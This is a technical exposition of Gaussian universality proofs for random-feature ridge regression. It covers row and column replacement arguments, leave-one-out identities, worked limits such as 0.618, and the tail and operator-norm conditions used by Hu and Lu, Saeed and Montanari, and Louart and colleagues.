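Lindeberg's argument does not work for single entries, because the rest of the matrix carries information about the entry being replaced. With p > d and tanh features, any d features with linearly independent weight vectors determine an example's input z_i, and hence all its other features, because tanh is invertible.

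Chatterjee's full theorem allows the coordinates of u to be dependent, but its error bound then includes a term for each u_i that depends on the difference between the conditional mean of u_i, given the earlier coordinates, and the mean of its replacement. For most tanh features beyond the first d in a row, this difference is of order one. The first derivative of the training loss with respect to one entry is of order 1/(n√p), so about np such terms sum to order √p, and the bound grows with the size of the problem instead of shrinking.

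Whole rows can be exchanged because, once W is fixed, each row depends only on its own input, and the inputs are independent. Each step replaces one row, x_i, with its surrogate g_i. The leave-one-out problem, which is the fitting problem with example i removed, stays the same and corresponds to R_i in the central limit theorem. Its minimiser is independent of x_i, unlike θ̂.

Replacing a whole row requires a different argument from replacing a single entry, because xᵀθ is of order one and a Taylor expansion around x_i = 0 would not have a small remainder. Adding one example changes the training loss by order 1/n, and the change depends on the new row mainly through its prediction xᵀθ at the leave-one-out minimiser. If this prediction is Gaussian up to an error of order 1/√p, replacing the row changes the expected loss by about 1/(n√p). All n replacements together then change it by about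 1/√p, which matches the rate in Hu and Lu's theorem up to logarithms.

So each step that replaces a row needs its own central limit theorem. Independent rows with the right means and covariances are not enough. Han and Shen constructed a matrix with such rows for which least squares does not have the Gaussian error.

Columns can be exchanged if the inputs, instead of the weights, are held fixed. Column j then depends only on w_j, and the weight vectors are independent. Its Gaussian replacement is a vector of length n with the same mean and covariance over the random choice of w_j. For an odd activation and Gaussian weights, that covariance is approximately

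μ1²·z_iᵀz_k/d, plus μ2² when i = k,

so the new column has the form of a linear function of the inputs plus independent noise. Replacing all p columns leads to the same Gaussian matrix model as replacing all n rows, with both inputs and weights random. The labels depend only on the inputs, so they stay fixed throughout. Hu and Lu's assumptions include the independence of the weight vectors that this version needs, although their own proof exchanges rows.

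In the phrase "one feature at a time", "feature" can therefore mean a single number x_ij, the function σ(w_jᵀz) evaluated on all the examples, or, loosely, the whole feature vector of one example.

| Piece exchanged | What it contains | Held fixed | Independent of the other pieces? | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | One feature of one example | W | No | np |
| Row | All features of one example | W | Yes | n |
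| Column | One feature of all examples | Inputs | Yes | p |

If the entries of X are independent, as in the results from Korada and Montanari through Han and Shen, one can replace them one at a time. In a random-feature problem, replacing one feature at a time requires replacing a whole column.

### A continuous path instead of steps

Saeed and Montanari avoid discrete replacements altogether. They move from the Gaussian matrix G to the true feature matrix X along the path

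U_t = sin(t)·X + cos(t)·G,

with t running from 0 to π/2. In the simplest case, X and G are independent with mean zero and their rows have covariance Σ. The rows of U_t then also have covariance Σ at every t, because sin²(t) + cos²(t) = 1. The difference between the expected losses at the two ends is the integral of the rate of change along the path, so it is enough to show that this rate is small.

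The proof uses the two matched moments to show that the path's velocity, cos(t)·X − sin(t)·G, is uncorrelated with U_t, since their covariance is sin(t)cos(t)Σ − cos(t)sin(t)Σ = 0. If X were Gaussian, the velocity would also be independent of U_t, and the expected value of any smooth function of U_t would stay constant along the path. For the true features the two are only uncorrelated, so the proof has to bound how much the expected value changes. Because all rows move together, the proof doesn't need to track how far θ̂ moves when a single row changes. Combined with a smooth approximation of the minimum, this lets Saeed and Montanari treat losses that are not convex.

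## Why do two moments suffice for squared loss?

With squared loss and a ridge penalty, the minimisation over θ has an explicit solution, so we can calculate exactly how much one row or column of X changes the training loss. In both cases, the change is a ratio. The numerator is quadratic in the new row or column, so the numerator's average depends only on second moments, and the denominator is nearly constant.

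### The training loss in closed form

Let y be the vector of n labels. Setting the gradient of the objective to zero gives

θ̂ = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

It is convenient to work with the n by n matrix K = XXᵀ + nλI. Since XᵀK = (XᵀX + nλI)Xᵀ, the minimiser is also θ̂ = XᵀK⁻¹y, and the vector of training residuals is

y − Xθ̂ = y − XXᵀK⁻¹y = nλK⁻¹y.

The data-fit term is the squared length of this vector divided by n, which is nλ²yᵀK⁻²y. The penalty is λ‖θ̂‖² = λyᵀK⁻¹XXᵀK⁻¹y, and replacing XXᵀ by K − nλI turns it into λyᵀK⁻¹y − nλ²yᵀK⁻²y. Adding the two leaves the training loss:

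L = λyᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y.

We can recover the data-fit term from L alone. Differentiating gives dL/dλ = yᵀK⁻¹y − nλyᵀK⁻²y, which equals ‖θ̂‖², so

data-fit term = L − λ·dL/dλ.

In the earlier case with one training example and one feature, L = λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 this gives 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, as before.

This relation extends universality from the training loss to the data-fit term. For a fixed θ, the objective is affine in λ, and L is its minimum over θ, so L is concave in λ. When concave functions converge pointwise on an interval to a differentiable limit, their derivatives converge to the derivative of that limit. Therefore, if L has the same differentiable limit for the true features and the Gaussian surrogate throughout an interval of λ, the limits of the data-fit term and the norm of θ̂ also match there.

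### What one new example adds

Fix W and remove example k, but keep the penalty coefficient at nλ. Let θ₋k be the minimiser of this leave-one-out problem, and let

Q = (X₋kᵀX₋k + nλI)⁻¹,

where X₋k is X without row k. The leave-one-out objective, multiplied by n, is exactly its minimum plus δᵀQ⁻¹δ, where δ = θ − θ₋k. Restoring the example adds (y_k − x_kᵀθ)². Define the leave-one-out residual and leverage as

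r = y_k − x_kᵀθ₋k and t = x_kᵀQx_k.

Suppose we move the prediction for example k by an amount a towards its label. The cheapest δ that does this costs a²/t on the other examples and the penalty, and the remaining squared error on example k is (r − a)². The sum is smallest at a = rt/(1 + t), so adding the example raises nL by

(y_k − x_kᵀθ₋k)² / (1 + x_kᵀQx_k) = r²/(1 + t).

For example, an example with a leave-one-out residual of 1.2 and a leverage of 0.8 adds 1.44/1.8 = 0.8 to the regularized training loss. The prediction moves by 0.53, leaving a training residual of 0.67. The example's own squared error accounts for 0.44 of the added 0.8, and the other 0.36 comes from fitting the remaining examples less well and from the change in the penalty.

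Statisticians usually define leverage with the example included, as h = x_kᵀ(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹x_k. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026), which studies the removal of training data from fitted models, converts the leave-one-out leverage t to this form with h = t/(1 + t). A leave-one-out leverage of 0.8 therefore corresponds to an ordinary leverage of 0.44. The training residual is r/(1 + t) = (1 − h)r, the identity that the review *Ridge Regularization* (2020) uses to compute all n leave-one-out residuals from a single fit. These identities are exact only if the penalty coefficient stays at nλ when the example is removed, whereas retraining with the same λ on n − 1 examples would change it to (n − 1)λ.

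If we add the examples one at a time, starting from none, we can write nL as a sum of n such terms. *An Identity for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2011) proves an identity of this kind, which relates the errors of a predictor that processes the examples in sequence to the minimum loss on the whole dataset.

### Replacing a row

Step k of the replacement changes row k from x_k to g_k and leaves θ₋k and Q unchanged. We assume an odd activation such as tanh, so the features have mean zero and Σ has bounded operator norm.

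Averaging the numerator over the new example, with θ₋k held fixed, gives

E(y − xᵀθ₋k)² = E y² − 2θ₋kᵀE[xy] + θ₋kᵀΣθ₋k.

The average of the numerator depends on the pair (y, x) only through its second moments. The label rule is the same in both problems, so E y² is too. Σ is the same by construction, or differs by order 1/√d in operator norm if we use the explicit surrogate μ1Wᵀz + μ2ξ. E[xy] differs by at most order 1/√d in length, because nearly all of the covariance between a feature and the label comes from their linear parts. Comparing θ₋k with θ = 0 shows that ‖θ₋k‖² is at most the sum of the squared labels divided by nλ, which is of order one. The average of the numerator therefore changes by at most order 1/√n.

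The denominator contains the random quantity t = xᵀQx. Since x is independent of Q, its average over x is

τ = tr(QΣ),

where tr denotes the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. This value depends on the new row only through its covariance. All eigenvalues of Q are at most 1/(nλ), so τ is of order one. For a Gaussian row, the variance of t is 2·tr(QΣQΣ), a sum of p terms of order 1/n², so t typically differs from τ by about 1/√n. The same order holds for the true features when the activation has a bounded slope, by a concentration inequality for functions of Gaussian inputs.

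These estimates let us treat the denominator as constant. The difference between 1/(1 + t) and 1/(1 + τ) is at most |t − τ|, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

|E[r²/(1 + t)] − E[r²]/(1 + τ)| ≤ √(E r⁴)·√(E(t − τ)²).

The right side is of order 1/√n if r has a bounded fourth moment. Fourth moments therefore affect the size of the error but not the limit.

The orders now add up as follows:

- One example contributes an amount of order one to nL, and hence of order 1/n to L.
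- Exchanging its features changes the average contribution to nL by about n^(−1/2), and to L by about n^(−3/2).
- All n exchanges together change E L by at most about n^(−1/2).

This bound can be pessimistic. When the entries are independent and the labels are pure noise, the covariance between r² and t and the variance of t are both of order 1/n, so each step changes nL by only about 1/n on average. The two expected training losses then differ by order 1/n.

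### From averages to limits

The argument so far compares E L(X) with E L(G), but universality concerns limits in probability, so we also need to bound the variance of L. By the Efron–Stein inequality, the variance of a function of independent pieces is at most the sum, over the pieces, of the mean squared change when we remove that piece. Removing row k changes L by r²/(n(1 + t)), which is at most r²/n. With W fixed, the variance of L is therefore at most about n·E r⁴/n², which is of order 1/n. Both L(X) and L(G) stay within about 1/√n of their averages, so L(X) − L(G) tends to zero in probability. If one of them converges to c, so does the other.

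Hu and Lu use test functions instead, which also produce the inequality between probabilities in their theorem. Take a smooth function φ that is 0 within ε of c and 1 at distances greater than 2ε. Then

P(|L(X) − c| ≥ 2ε) ≤ E φ(L(X)) and E φ(L(G)) ≤ P(|L(G) − c| ≥ ε),

so it is enough to compare E φ(L(X)) with E φ(L(G)). At each step, expand φ around the leave-one-out loss, which is independent of the row being exchanged. The linear term multiplies φ′, which is of order 1/ε, by the difference in averages, so over n steps it contributes about 1/(ε√n). The quadratic term multiplies φ″, of order 1/ε², by the square of a change of order 1/n, so over n steps it contributes about 1/(ε²n). This is no larger than the linear contribution once n is at least 1/ε². Hu and Lu state the bound in terms of p, which grows in proportion to n, and this is why their theorem requires p ≥ 1/ε².

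### Calculating a limit: 0.618

The row formula also gives the value of the limit. Let n = p and λ = 1, let the entries of X be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the labels be independent noise with mean 0 and variance s². This example shows how two very different distributions lead to the same limit, although it is not a random-feature problem.

Multiply XᵀX + nλI by its own inverse and take the trace. The result is p, which splits into

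p = Σ_k x_kᵀ(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹x_k + nλ·tr(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹.

Each term of the sum is an ordinary leverage, close to τ/(1 + τ). The last trace is close to τ because Σ = I and removing one row changes the trace only by order 1/n. Dividing by n gives, in the limit,

1 = τ/(1 + τ) + τ, or τ² + τ − 1 = 0,

and the positive solution is τ = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

The training residual of example k is r/(1 + t), in which the coefficient of y_k is 1/(1 + t). From the closed form, this coefficient is also nλ times the k-th diagonal entry of K⁻¹. Since the labels are uncorrelated noise, only the diagonal of K⁻¹ contributes to the expected loss, so

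L → s²/(1 + τ) = s²/1.618 ≈ 0.618s².

The calculation used only the means, the variances and the concentration of t, so the limit is the same for random signs and for Gaussian entries. At finite sizes the two differ. With n = p = 600, the standard deviation of t is about 0.015 for signs and 0.039 for Gaussian entries. It is smaller for signs because their squares are always 1, so the diagonal of Q contributes no randomness. For very small problems, even the expected losses are visibly different:

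| n = p | Expected loss, sign entries | Expected loss, Gaussian entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500s² | 0.656s² |
| 2 | 0.583s² | about 0.64s² |
| Limit | 0.618s² | 0.618s² |

Repeating the calculation for general λ gives λτ(1 + τ) = 1 and L = s²/(1 + τ). Differentiating at λ = 1 gives dL/dλ ≈ 0.171s², so the data-fit term tends to about 0.447s². As a check, the derivative is also ‖θ̂‖², so the mean squared leave-one-out residual is s² + 0.171s² = 1.171s², and dividing by (1.618)² gives 0.447s² again.

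The example-by-example sum is also consistent. If we fix the penalty coefficient at its final value of nλ and add the rows one by one, the first row raises nL by about 0.50s² and the last by about 0.72s². The average increase over all n rows is 0.618s².

### Replacing a column

Now hold the inputs and labels fixed instead of W. Let u be one column of X, and let R be the inverse of K with that column removed. The Sherman–Morrison formula describes how an inverse changes when we add the product of a vector with its own transpose:

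(R⁻¹ + uuᵀ)⁻¹ = R − Ruuᵀ R/(1 + uᵀRu).

Multiplying by λ and by y on both sides gives the training loss with the new feature:

L = λyᵀRy − λ(yᵀRu)²/(1 + uᵀRu).

A new feature can only lower the loss. The amount depends on how strongly the feature correlates with nλRy, the residual vector of the fit without it.

Let Φ = E[uuᵀ] be the n by n second-moment matrix of a column, where the expectation is over the column's random weight vector. The numerator has mean yᵀRΦRy, and the quadratic form in the denominator concentrates around tr(RΦ). All eigenvalues of R are at most 1/(nλ), so if the labels and the operator norm of Φ are bounded, (yᵀRu)² is of order 1/n, and so is one column's contribution to L. Replacing the column with a Gaussian one that has the same Φ changes its average contribution by at most about n^(−3/2). Replacing all p columns changes L by at most about n^(−1/2), as in the row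 version.

Louart, Liao and Couillet (2017), in *A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks*, carried out this kind of analysis for ridge regression with random features. They remove one feature at a time and use the concentration of uᵀRu, but instead of exchanging columns they calculate the limit directly. Their theorem allows any activation with a bounded slope, including ReLU, and weights that are smooth enough functions of Gaussian variables. The inputs can be any fixed vectors as long as the matrix with rows z_i/√d has bounded operator norm, and the labels can be any bounded numbers. They show that the average of nK⁻¹ is close in operator norm to

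Q̄ = ((p/n)·Φ/(1 + δ) + λI)⁻¹,

where δ is the unique positive solution of δ = tr(ΦQ̄)/n. The error is at most of order n^(−1/2+ε) for any ε > 0. Since L = λyᵀK⁻¹y, the training loss is close to (λ/n)yᵀQ̄y. If y lies along an eigenvector of Φ with eigenvalue φ, this approximation leaves a fraction

λ/(λ + (p/n)φ/(1 + δ))

of the mean squared label as training loss. The loss is therefore low when the labels line up with the eigenvectors that have large eigenvalues.

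With Φ = I, n = p and λ = 1, the equation for δ becomes δ² + δ − 1 = 0, which gives 0.618 again. Louart and colleagues state their result for the data-fit term, and their explicit formula gives 0.447s² in this case. They derive it by approximating the average of K⁻², and note that differentiating with respect to the penalty would also work.

### How the two Gaussian models differ

The column argument leads to the matrix Φ^(1/2)N, where N is an n by p matrix of independent standard Gaussian variables. Its columns are independent, and its rows are correlated because the training inputs are related to one another. In the row version, W is fixed, the rows are independent, and their p by p covariance is Σ. With Gaussian inputs and random weights, the two models agree after linearisation. But the column version doesn't need linearisation, because we can calculate Φ directly from the inputs. With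 ReLU and Gaussian weights, for example, two inputs a and b, each divided by √d, have the entry

Φ_ab = ‖a‖‖b‖·(c·arccos(−c) + √(1 − c²))/(2π),

where c is the cosine of the angle between them.

This makes the column version applicable to real data. Louart and colleagues tested it on MNIST images of handwritten sevens and nines, with 784 pixels, 1,024 training images, 512 random features and labels of ±1. They averaged over 100 draws of the weights. The data-fit term followed the theoretical curve closely across a range of penalties for three activations with bounded slopes. The agreement was slightly worse, but still good, for activations that were discontinuous or had unbounded slopes. The test error also matched a formula that they conjectured but could not prove with their concentration method.

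Matching the first two moments of the weights does not guarantee matching those of the features, because Φ can depend on the entire distribution of the weights. Louart and colleagues demonstrated this with the activation 1 − t²/2 on a task with two classes that differ only in their covariance. The network classified with some success when its weights were Gaussian, but it failed with random-sign weights of the same mean and variance, where its test error exceeded 1, the mean squared size of the labels. The two networks have different matrices Φ, so they have different Gaussian surrogates.

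### Why θᵀx need not be Gaussian

In the row version, the prediction xᵀθ₋k affects the average contribution of a new example only through E(y − xᵀθ₋k)². Under the absolute loss, errors with the same mean square can have different average losses. For example, an error that is ±1 with equal probability and a standard Gaussian error both have mean square 1, but their mean absolute values are 1 and about 0.80. A proof for the absolute loss therefore requires more information about the distribution of the prediction, which a central limit theorem can provide.

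A variation on the earlier example shows that the prediction can be far from Gaussian. Keep n = p, λ = 1 and independent entries, but let each label equal the example's first feature. Removing that feature's column from the fit leaves the kind of matrix studied above, and u = y. Then yᵀRy tends to 0.618, and the column formula gives

L → 0.618 − 0.618²/1.618 = 0.618/1.618 ≈ 0.382,

for signs and Gaussian entries alike. The fitted coefficient of the first feature also tends to 0.382, while the squares of all the other coefficients add up to only about 0.065. With sign features, the prediction for a fresh example is therefore ±0.382 plus nearly Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.26. Its distribution has two humps, but the training loss has the same limit as with Gaussian features, whose predictions are Gaussian.

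Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, found the same separation for the test error. They simulated a noisy linear teacher, using independent features with two-humped distributions, p = 30 and n = 50. With squared loss, the Gaussian surrogate predicted the test error correctly even though the model's predictions on fresh examples were not Gaussian. When they mixed some absolute error into the loss, the surrogate no longer matched the test error. Their formula for the squared-loss test error depends on the features only through their mean and covariance, but its derivation relies on a conjectured extension of a Gaussian comparison theorem.

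Rigorous work on the test error also relies on the concentration of quadratic forms used in the denominator argument. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, assume this concentration over both the random inputs and the random weights, but do not assume that predictions are Gaussian. Under further technical conditions, they prove a formula for the test error of ridge regression whose relative error is about n^(−1/2) + p^(−1/2), up to logarithms. The formula depends on the feature map through its eigenvalues and on how the target function splits among the corresponding eigenfunctions. They acknowledge that many nonlinear feature maps do not satisfy the concentration assumption as they state it.

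Two moments are not enough even for squared loss if the denominator does not concentrate. When t varies by order one across examples, the average of r²/(1 + t) depends on the distribution of t, not just its mean. Han and Shen trace the failure in their least-squares counterexample to the spectrum of the sample covariance matrix, which can differ between two sets of independent rows even when their means and covariances are identical.

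## What do sub-Gaussian tails and operator-norm bounds contribute?

The row argument for squared loss used three facts: the covariance Σ has bounded operator norm, the leave-one-out residual r has a bounded fourth moment, and the leverage t = xᵀQx stays close to its average. If the inputs are Gaussian, the labels have a finite fourth moment, and the activation is centred with bounded slope, then all three follow from a bound on the operator norm of the weight matrix W.

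### The norm of W

Let W have independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/d. Hu and Lu use a standard bound, which holds for some constant c > 0 and every s ≥ 0:

P(‖W‖ ≥ 1 + √(p/d) + s) ≤ 2 exp(−c·d·s²).

Setting s = √(p/d) gives

P(‖W‖ ≥ 1 + 2√(p/d)) ≤ 2e^(−cp).

If p/d = 4, ‖W‖ is typically close to 3, and the probability that it reaches 5 shrinks exponentially in p.

Unit-length columns alone do not guarantee a bounded operator norm. A matrix whose columns are 400 copies of one unit vector w has norm √400 = 20. All 400 features are then equal, so the unit-length coefficient vector with every entry equal to 1/20 gives the prediction 20·σ(wᵀz). With p copies, the corresponding prediction is √p·σ(wᵀz), which grows with p.

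A net argument shows why independent columns behave better. The norm of W is the maximum of aᵀWb over unit vectors a in d dimensions and b in p dimensions. For a fixed pair, aᵀWb is Gaussian with variance 1/d, so it exceeds s/2 with probability at most exp(−ds²/8). There are infinitely many pairs, but a finite set of at most 9^d unit vectors, called a net, comes within distance 1/4 of every unit vector a, and at most 9^p vectors do the same for b. Searching only the nets lowers the maximum by at most a factor of two. Adding up the probabilities gives

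P(‖W‖ ≥ s) ≤ 9^(d+p)·exp(−ds²/8),

which is small once s² exceeds 8·ln 9·(1 + p/d). For p/d = 4, the threshold is s ≈ 9.4. Gaussian comparison inequalities improve it to 3, but they need Gaussian entries. The net argument needs only sub-Gaussian tails, so it also works for the feature matrix X.

### From the norm of W to the tails of predictions

Fix W and θ, and treat the prediction θᵀσ(Wᵀz) as a function of the input z. Let Lip(σ) be the largest slope of σ, which is 1 for both ReLU and tanh. Moving the input from z to z′ changes the feature vector by at most

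‖σ(Wᵀz) − σ(Wᵀz′)‖ ≤ Lip(σ)·‖Wᵀ(z − z′)‖ ≤ Lip(σ)·‖W‖·‖z − z′‖.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the prediction changes by at most L‖z − z′‖, where

L = Lip(σ)·‖W‖·‖θ‖.

A function with this property is L-Lipschitz. By Gaussian concentration, an L-Lipschitz function of a standard Gaussian vector deviates from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−t²/(4L²)), whatever the dimension. So θᵀx is sub-Gaussian around its mean, with a constant that depends on p and d only through ‖W‖.

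This bounds the fourth moment of xᵀθ₋k, and hence that of the leave-one-out residual. It also bounds ‖Σ‖, which is the largest variance of any prediction xᵀθ with ‖θ‖ = 1. An L-Lipschitz function of a standard Gaussian vector has variance at most L², and these predictions have Lipschitz constant at most Lip(σ)‖W‖, so ‖Σ‖ ≤ Lip(σ)²‖W‖². For tanh with p/d = 4, this bound is about 9, while the linearised covariance μ1²WᵀW + μ2²I has norm about 3.3.

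A tail bound on each feature separately cannot replace the bound on ‖W‖. In the example with 400 equal columns, every feature is sub-Gaussian with the same constant, yet the prediction's standard deviation is 20 times that of a single feature.

Hu and Lu also use Gaussian tails to truncate the activation when they prove their central limit theorem. They replace σ with a smooth function that vanishes outside an interval of length proportional to √(log p). With probability at least 1 − 2/p, all p sums w_jᵀz stay inside the region where the two functions agree, so the replacement adds an error of at most a power of log p divided by √p. If the inputs had power-law tails, the interval would have to grow like a power of p, but the rest of their estimate works only if it grows no faster than a power of log p.

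### The norm of X

Suppose the features have mean zero. For fixed unit vectors a and b, now of lengths n and p, aᵀXb = Σ_i a_i·x_iᵀb is a weighted sum of n independent sub-Gaussian variables. It is therefore sub-Gaussian on the same scale, Lip(σ)‖W‖. The net argument gives

P(‖X‖ ≥ s) ≤ 2·9^(n+p)·exp(−c·s²/(Lip(σ)²‖W‖²)),

so with high probability ‖X‖ is at most a constant times Lip(σ)‖W‖(√n + √p).

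The sub-Gaussian tail decays just fast enough for this step. At s of order √n, its exponent is of order n, which can offset the 9^(n+p) pairs in the union bound over the nets. The centred quadratic feature (w_jᵀz)² − 1 exceeds C√n with probability roughly exp(−C√n/2), which is far too large for the same union bound to work. Bounding ‖X‖ for quadratic features therefore requires a different argument, though this does not prove that ‖X‖ is larger for them.

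The bound on ‖X‖ limits how fast the training objective changes with θ. By the triangle inequality, moving from θ to θ′ changes the square root of the average squared error by at most ‖X‖·‖θ − θ′‖/√n. When ‖X‖ is of order √n, a grid of coefficient vectors with fixed spacing approximates the minimum equally well at every problem size. The soft-minimum argument depends on this fixed spacing, and if ‖X‖ grew faster than √n, the grid would have to become finer as n increased.

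Features with a nonzero mean violate the bound. In that case, X is the sum of its centred part and μ0 times the n by p matrix of ones, which has a single nonzero singular value, μ0√(np). For ReLU with d = 200, n = 600 and p = 400, this value is about 195, while the centred part of the surrogate has an expected norm of at most about 42. The fitted coefficients have a small sum, so this singular value does little harm, but the proofs' assumptions exclude it. Saeed and Montanari require the surrogate's mean vector to have bounded length, and for ReLU its length is 0.4√p, or 8 when p = 400.

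Their result for random features requires E σ(G) = 0 and three bounded derivatives, but the activation need not be odd. It therefore covers log(1 + e^t), a smooth version of ReLU, after its mean is subtracted. Hu and Lu sketch a way to keep the mean. They fix the sum of the coefficients at some value m, so that the mean adds the constant μ0·m to every prediction, then compare the two centred problems and minimise over m. They do not prove that the comparison holds for all m simultaneously, but suggest using the convexity of the minimum as a function of m.

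### Why quadratic forms need more than sub-Gaussian predictions

For a Gaussian row with mean zero and covariance Σ, the Hanson–Wright inequality bounds how far the leverage strays from its average:

P(|xᵀQx − tr(QΣ)| ≥ s) ≤ 2 exp(−c·n·min(s², s)),

where c depends on λ, ‖Σ‖ and p/n. The same inequality holds for independent sub-Gaussian coordinates with mean zero. Random features have dependent coordinates, so they need another argument.

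The Lipschitz property provides one. The square root of t is the length of Q^(1/2)x. All eigenvalues of Q are at most 1/(nλ), so changing x by δ changes this length by at most ‖δ‖/√(nλ). As a function of the input z, √t is therefore Lipschitz with constant

Lip(σ)·‖W‖/√(nλ).

With Lip(σ) = 1, ‖W‖ = 3, λ = 1 and n = 600, the constant is about 0.12, so the standard deviation of √t is at most about that. This bound shrinks like 1/√n as the problem grows. Since t is of order one, it also stays within about 1/√n of its mean.

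This argument uses the concentration of the length of Q^(1/2)x, which is a nonlinear function of x, but sub-Gaussian predictions give concentration only for linear functions of x. For example, suppose each x is, with equal probability, either 0 or √2 times a standard Gaussian vector. Then x has mean zero and identity covariance, and every prediction xᵀθ with ‖θ‖ = 1 is sub-Gaussian. But the leverage is 0 for about half the examples and close to 2·tr(Q) for the rest.

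We can calculate what this does to the training loss in the earlier example with n = p, λ = 1 and noise labels of variance s². Let τ be the limit of tr(Q). The trace identity becomes

1 = (1/2)·2τ/(1 + 2τ) + τ,

which simplifies to 2τ² = 1, so τ ≈ 0.707. The training loss tends to

s²·(1/2 + (1/2)/(1 + 2τ)) ≈ 0.707s²,

compared with 0.618s² for Gaussian features with the same mean and covariance. Saeed and Montanari's theorem excludes this example through its other main condition, because xᵀθ is a mixture of zero and a Gaussian variable and hence not close to Gaussian.

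The same effect can occur with ReLU features when the inputs vary strongly in length, even if no tail is heavy. Multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies all its ReLU features by the same number, so a random scale on the inputs becomes a random scale on the rows of X. This does not happen with standard Gaussian inputs because their lengths differ from √d by a relative amount of only about 1/√(2d).

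### The admissible set of weight matrices

The replacement argument treats W as fixed, but no useful bound can hold for every W. Hu and Lu therefore define an admissible set of matrices, prove the comparison for each matrix in the set, and show that a random W almost always belongs to it. The set has three conditions:

- The weight vectors are nearly orthogonal and have nearly unit length. All overlaps w_jᵀw_k, all overlaps w_jᵀβ with the signal direction, and all differences ‖w_j‖² − 1 are at most (log p)²/√p in absolute value.
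- ‖W‖ is at most 1 + 2√(p/d).
- The fitted coefficients are delocalised. Averaged over the inputs, the square of the largest coordinate is at most a power of log p divided by p, in the original problem, in the surrogate and in every partly replaced problem between them.

The first condition is still needed even when ‖W‖ is bounded. Suppose every weight vector appears twice. The norm of W is still bounded, but the two features in each pair share the same nonlinear remainder. The surrogate μ1Wᵀz + μ2ξ gives them independent noise instead, so averaging the pair would halve the noise variance and make the features look more informative than they are.

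Overlap with β matters for a different reason. If w_1 = β and the label is σ(βᵀz), the first feature equals the label, so setting its coefficient to 1 and the others to 0 fits every example exactly. The first surrogate feature, however, equals the label's linear part plus noise. A random w_1 has an overlap of only about 1/√d with β.

The overlap condition restricts the weights only when p is large. At p = 400, the bound (log p)²/√p is about 1.8, but the overlap between unit vectors is at most 1. The bound falls below 1 at around p = 5,500. For random weights with d = 200 and p = 400, the largest overlap is typically near 0.3, well below the bound. Hu and Lu's central limit theorem asymptotically allows even larger overlaps, up to almost p^(−3/8), because its error grows with the fourth power of √p times the largest overlap.

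The central limit theorem used in each step relies on the third condition. Once the first two conditions hold, the third is the only one whose proof still needs W to be random. Hu and Lu leave open whether every fixed W that satisfies the first two conditions also satisfies the third.

The probability that W fails any of the conditions is at most c·exp(−(log p)²/c) for some constant c. This is much larger than e^(−cp), but it still shrinks faster than any power of p. For a test function φ, splitting the average according to whether W is admissible gives

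|E φ(L(X)) − E φ(L(G))| ≤ (largest difference for an admissible W) + 2·max|φ|·P(W is not admissible).

The first term is of order 1/√p up to powers of log p and dominates the second, so the rare bad matrices do not affect the rate in the final theorem.

### Other versions of the assumptions

Hu and Lu say that their proof extends from Gaussian to independent sub-Gaussian weight vectors with some extra effort, mostly on the concentration inequalities, but they do not carry out the extension. The difficulty is that their inequalities apply to all Lipschitz functions of a Gaussian vector. For a vector of independent random signs, equally strong concentration holds for convex Lipschitz functions but not for all Lipschitz functions. For general sub-Gaussian vectors, even the length may fail to concentrate, as the coin example shows.

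Saeed and Montanari assume sub-Gaussian tails for the features themselves, but only in the directions allowed for θ. If the optimisation restricts θ to a set C, they require xᵀθ to be sub-Gaussian, with the same constant, for every θ in C of length at most one. Limiting the condition to C helps with neural tangent features, which come from linearising a two-layer network around its random initial weights W. For an input z and m neurons, the prediction has the form zᵀTσ′(Wᵀz), where T is a d by m matrix of coefficients. If T = abᵀ for unit vectors a and b, the prediction is the product of aᵀz and bᵀσ′(Wᵀz). When both factors are roughly Gaussian, the product has an exponential tail, which is too heavy to be sub-Gaussian. Their theorem rules out such a T by requiring the operator norm of T to be at most a constant divided by √d.

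Their proof uses the tail condition to keep a denominator away from zero. The soft minimum gives each θ on the grid a weight that decreases exponentially with its objective. The effect of one example on the soft minimum involves dividing by a number s between 0 and 1, the weighted average of exp(−β·loss) on that example, with weights taken from the problem without it. They replace 1/s by the polynomial

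1 + (1 − s) + (1 − s)² + … + (1 − s)^M,

whose error is (1 − s)^(M+1)/s. If s is at least 1/2, M = 10 gives an error below 0.001. If s can be as small as 0.01, the same accuracy needs M of about 1,150. A small s means that the example has a large loss under almost all the weight, and sub-Gaussian tails make this unlikely at every n. One value of M therefore works for all problem sizes. The resulting expression involves only a fixed number of predictions at a time, and these are jointly close to Gaussian when C lies in a domain of Gaussianity, a set of vectors θ for which xᵀθ is uniformly close to Gaussian.

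Tail bounds alone do not guarantee that C lies in such a domain. In one of Saeed and Montanari's counterexamples, x is ±√p times a randomly chosen coordinate vector, and every coefficient must be 1/√p or −1/√p. The covariance is the identity, and every allowed prediction is ±1 and therefore sub-Gaussian. If the loss is the absolute value of the prediction and there is no penalty, the training loss is always 1 for these features but at most about √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 for Gaussian features.

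Defilippis and colleagues state the concentration assumption of their test-error theorem in terms of the feature map's eigenfunctions. They collect these, scaled by the eigenvalues, into a possibly infinite vector ψ with covariance Σ. For every positive semidefinite A for which tr(ΣA) is finite, they require

P(|ψᵀAψ − tr(ΣA)| ≥ t·‖Σ^(1/2)AΣ^(1/2)‖_F) ≤ C·exp(−t/C),

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. They require the same of the corresponding vector for the random weights. The number of features does not appear in the condition, so the theorem can handle feature maps of infinite dimension.

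The inequality is demanding because A can select a single eigenfunction, which must then be sub-Gaussian with a constant that is the same for all eigenfunctions. A quadratic function of a Gaussian input, such as z_1z_2, fails this condition because it exceeds t with probability of roughly exp(−t). Nonlinear activations generally introduce such functions. Hu and Lu avoid the problem because they need concentration only for quadratic forms in the features, with a matrix Q that gives no single direction a weight above 1/(nλ).

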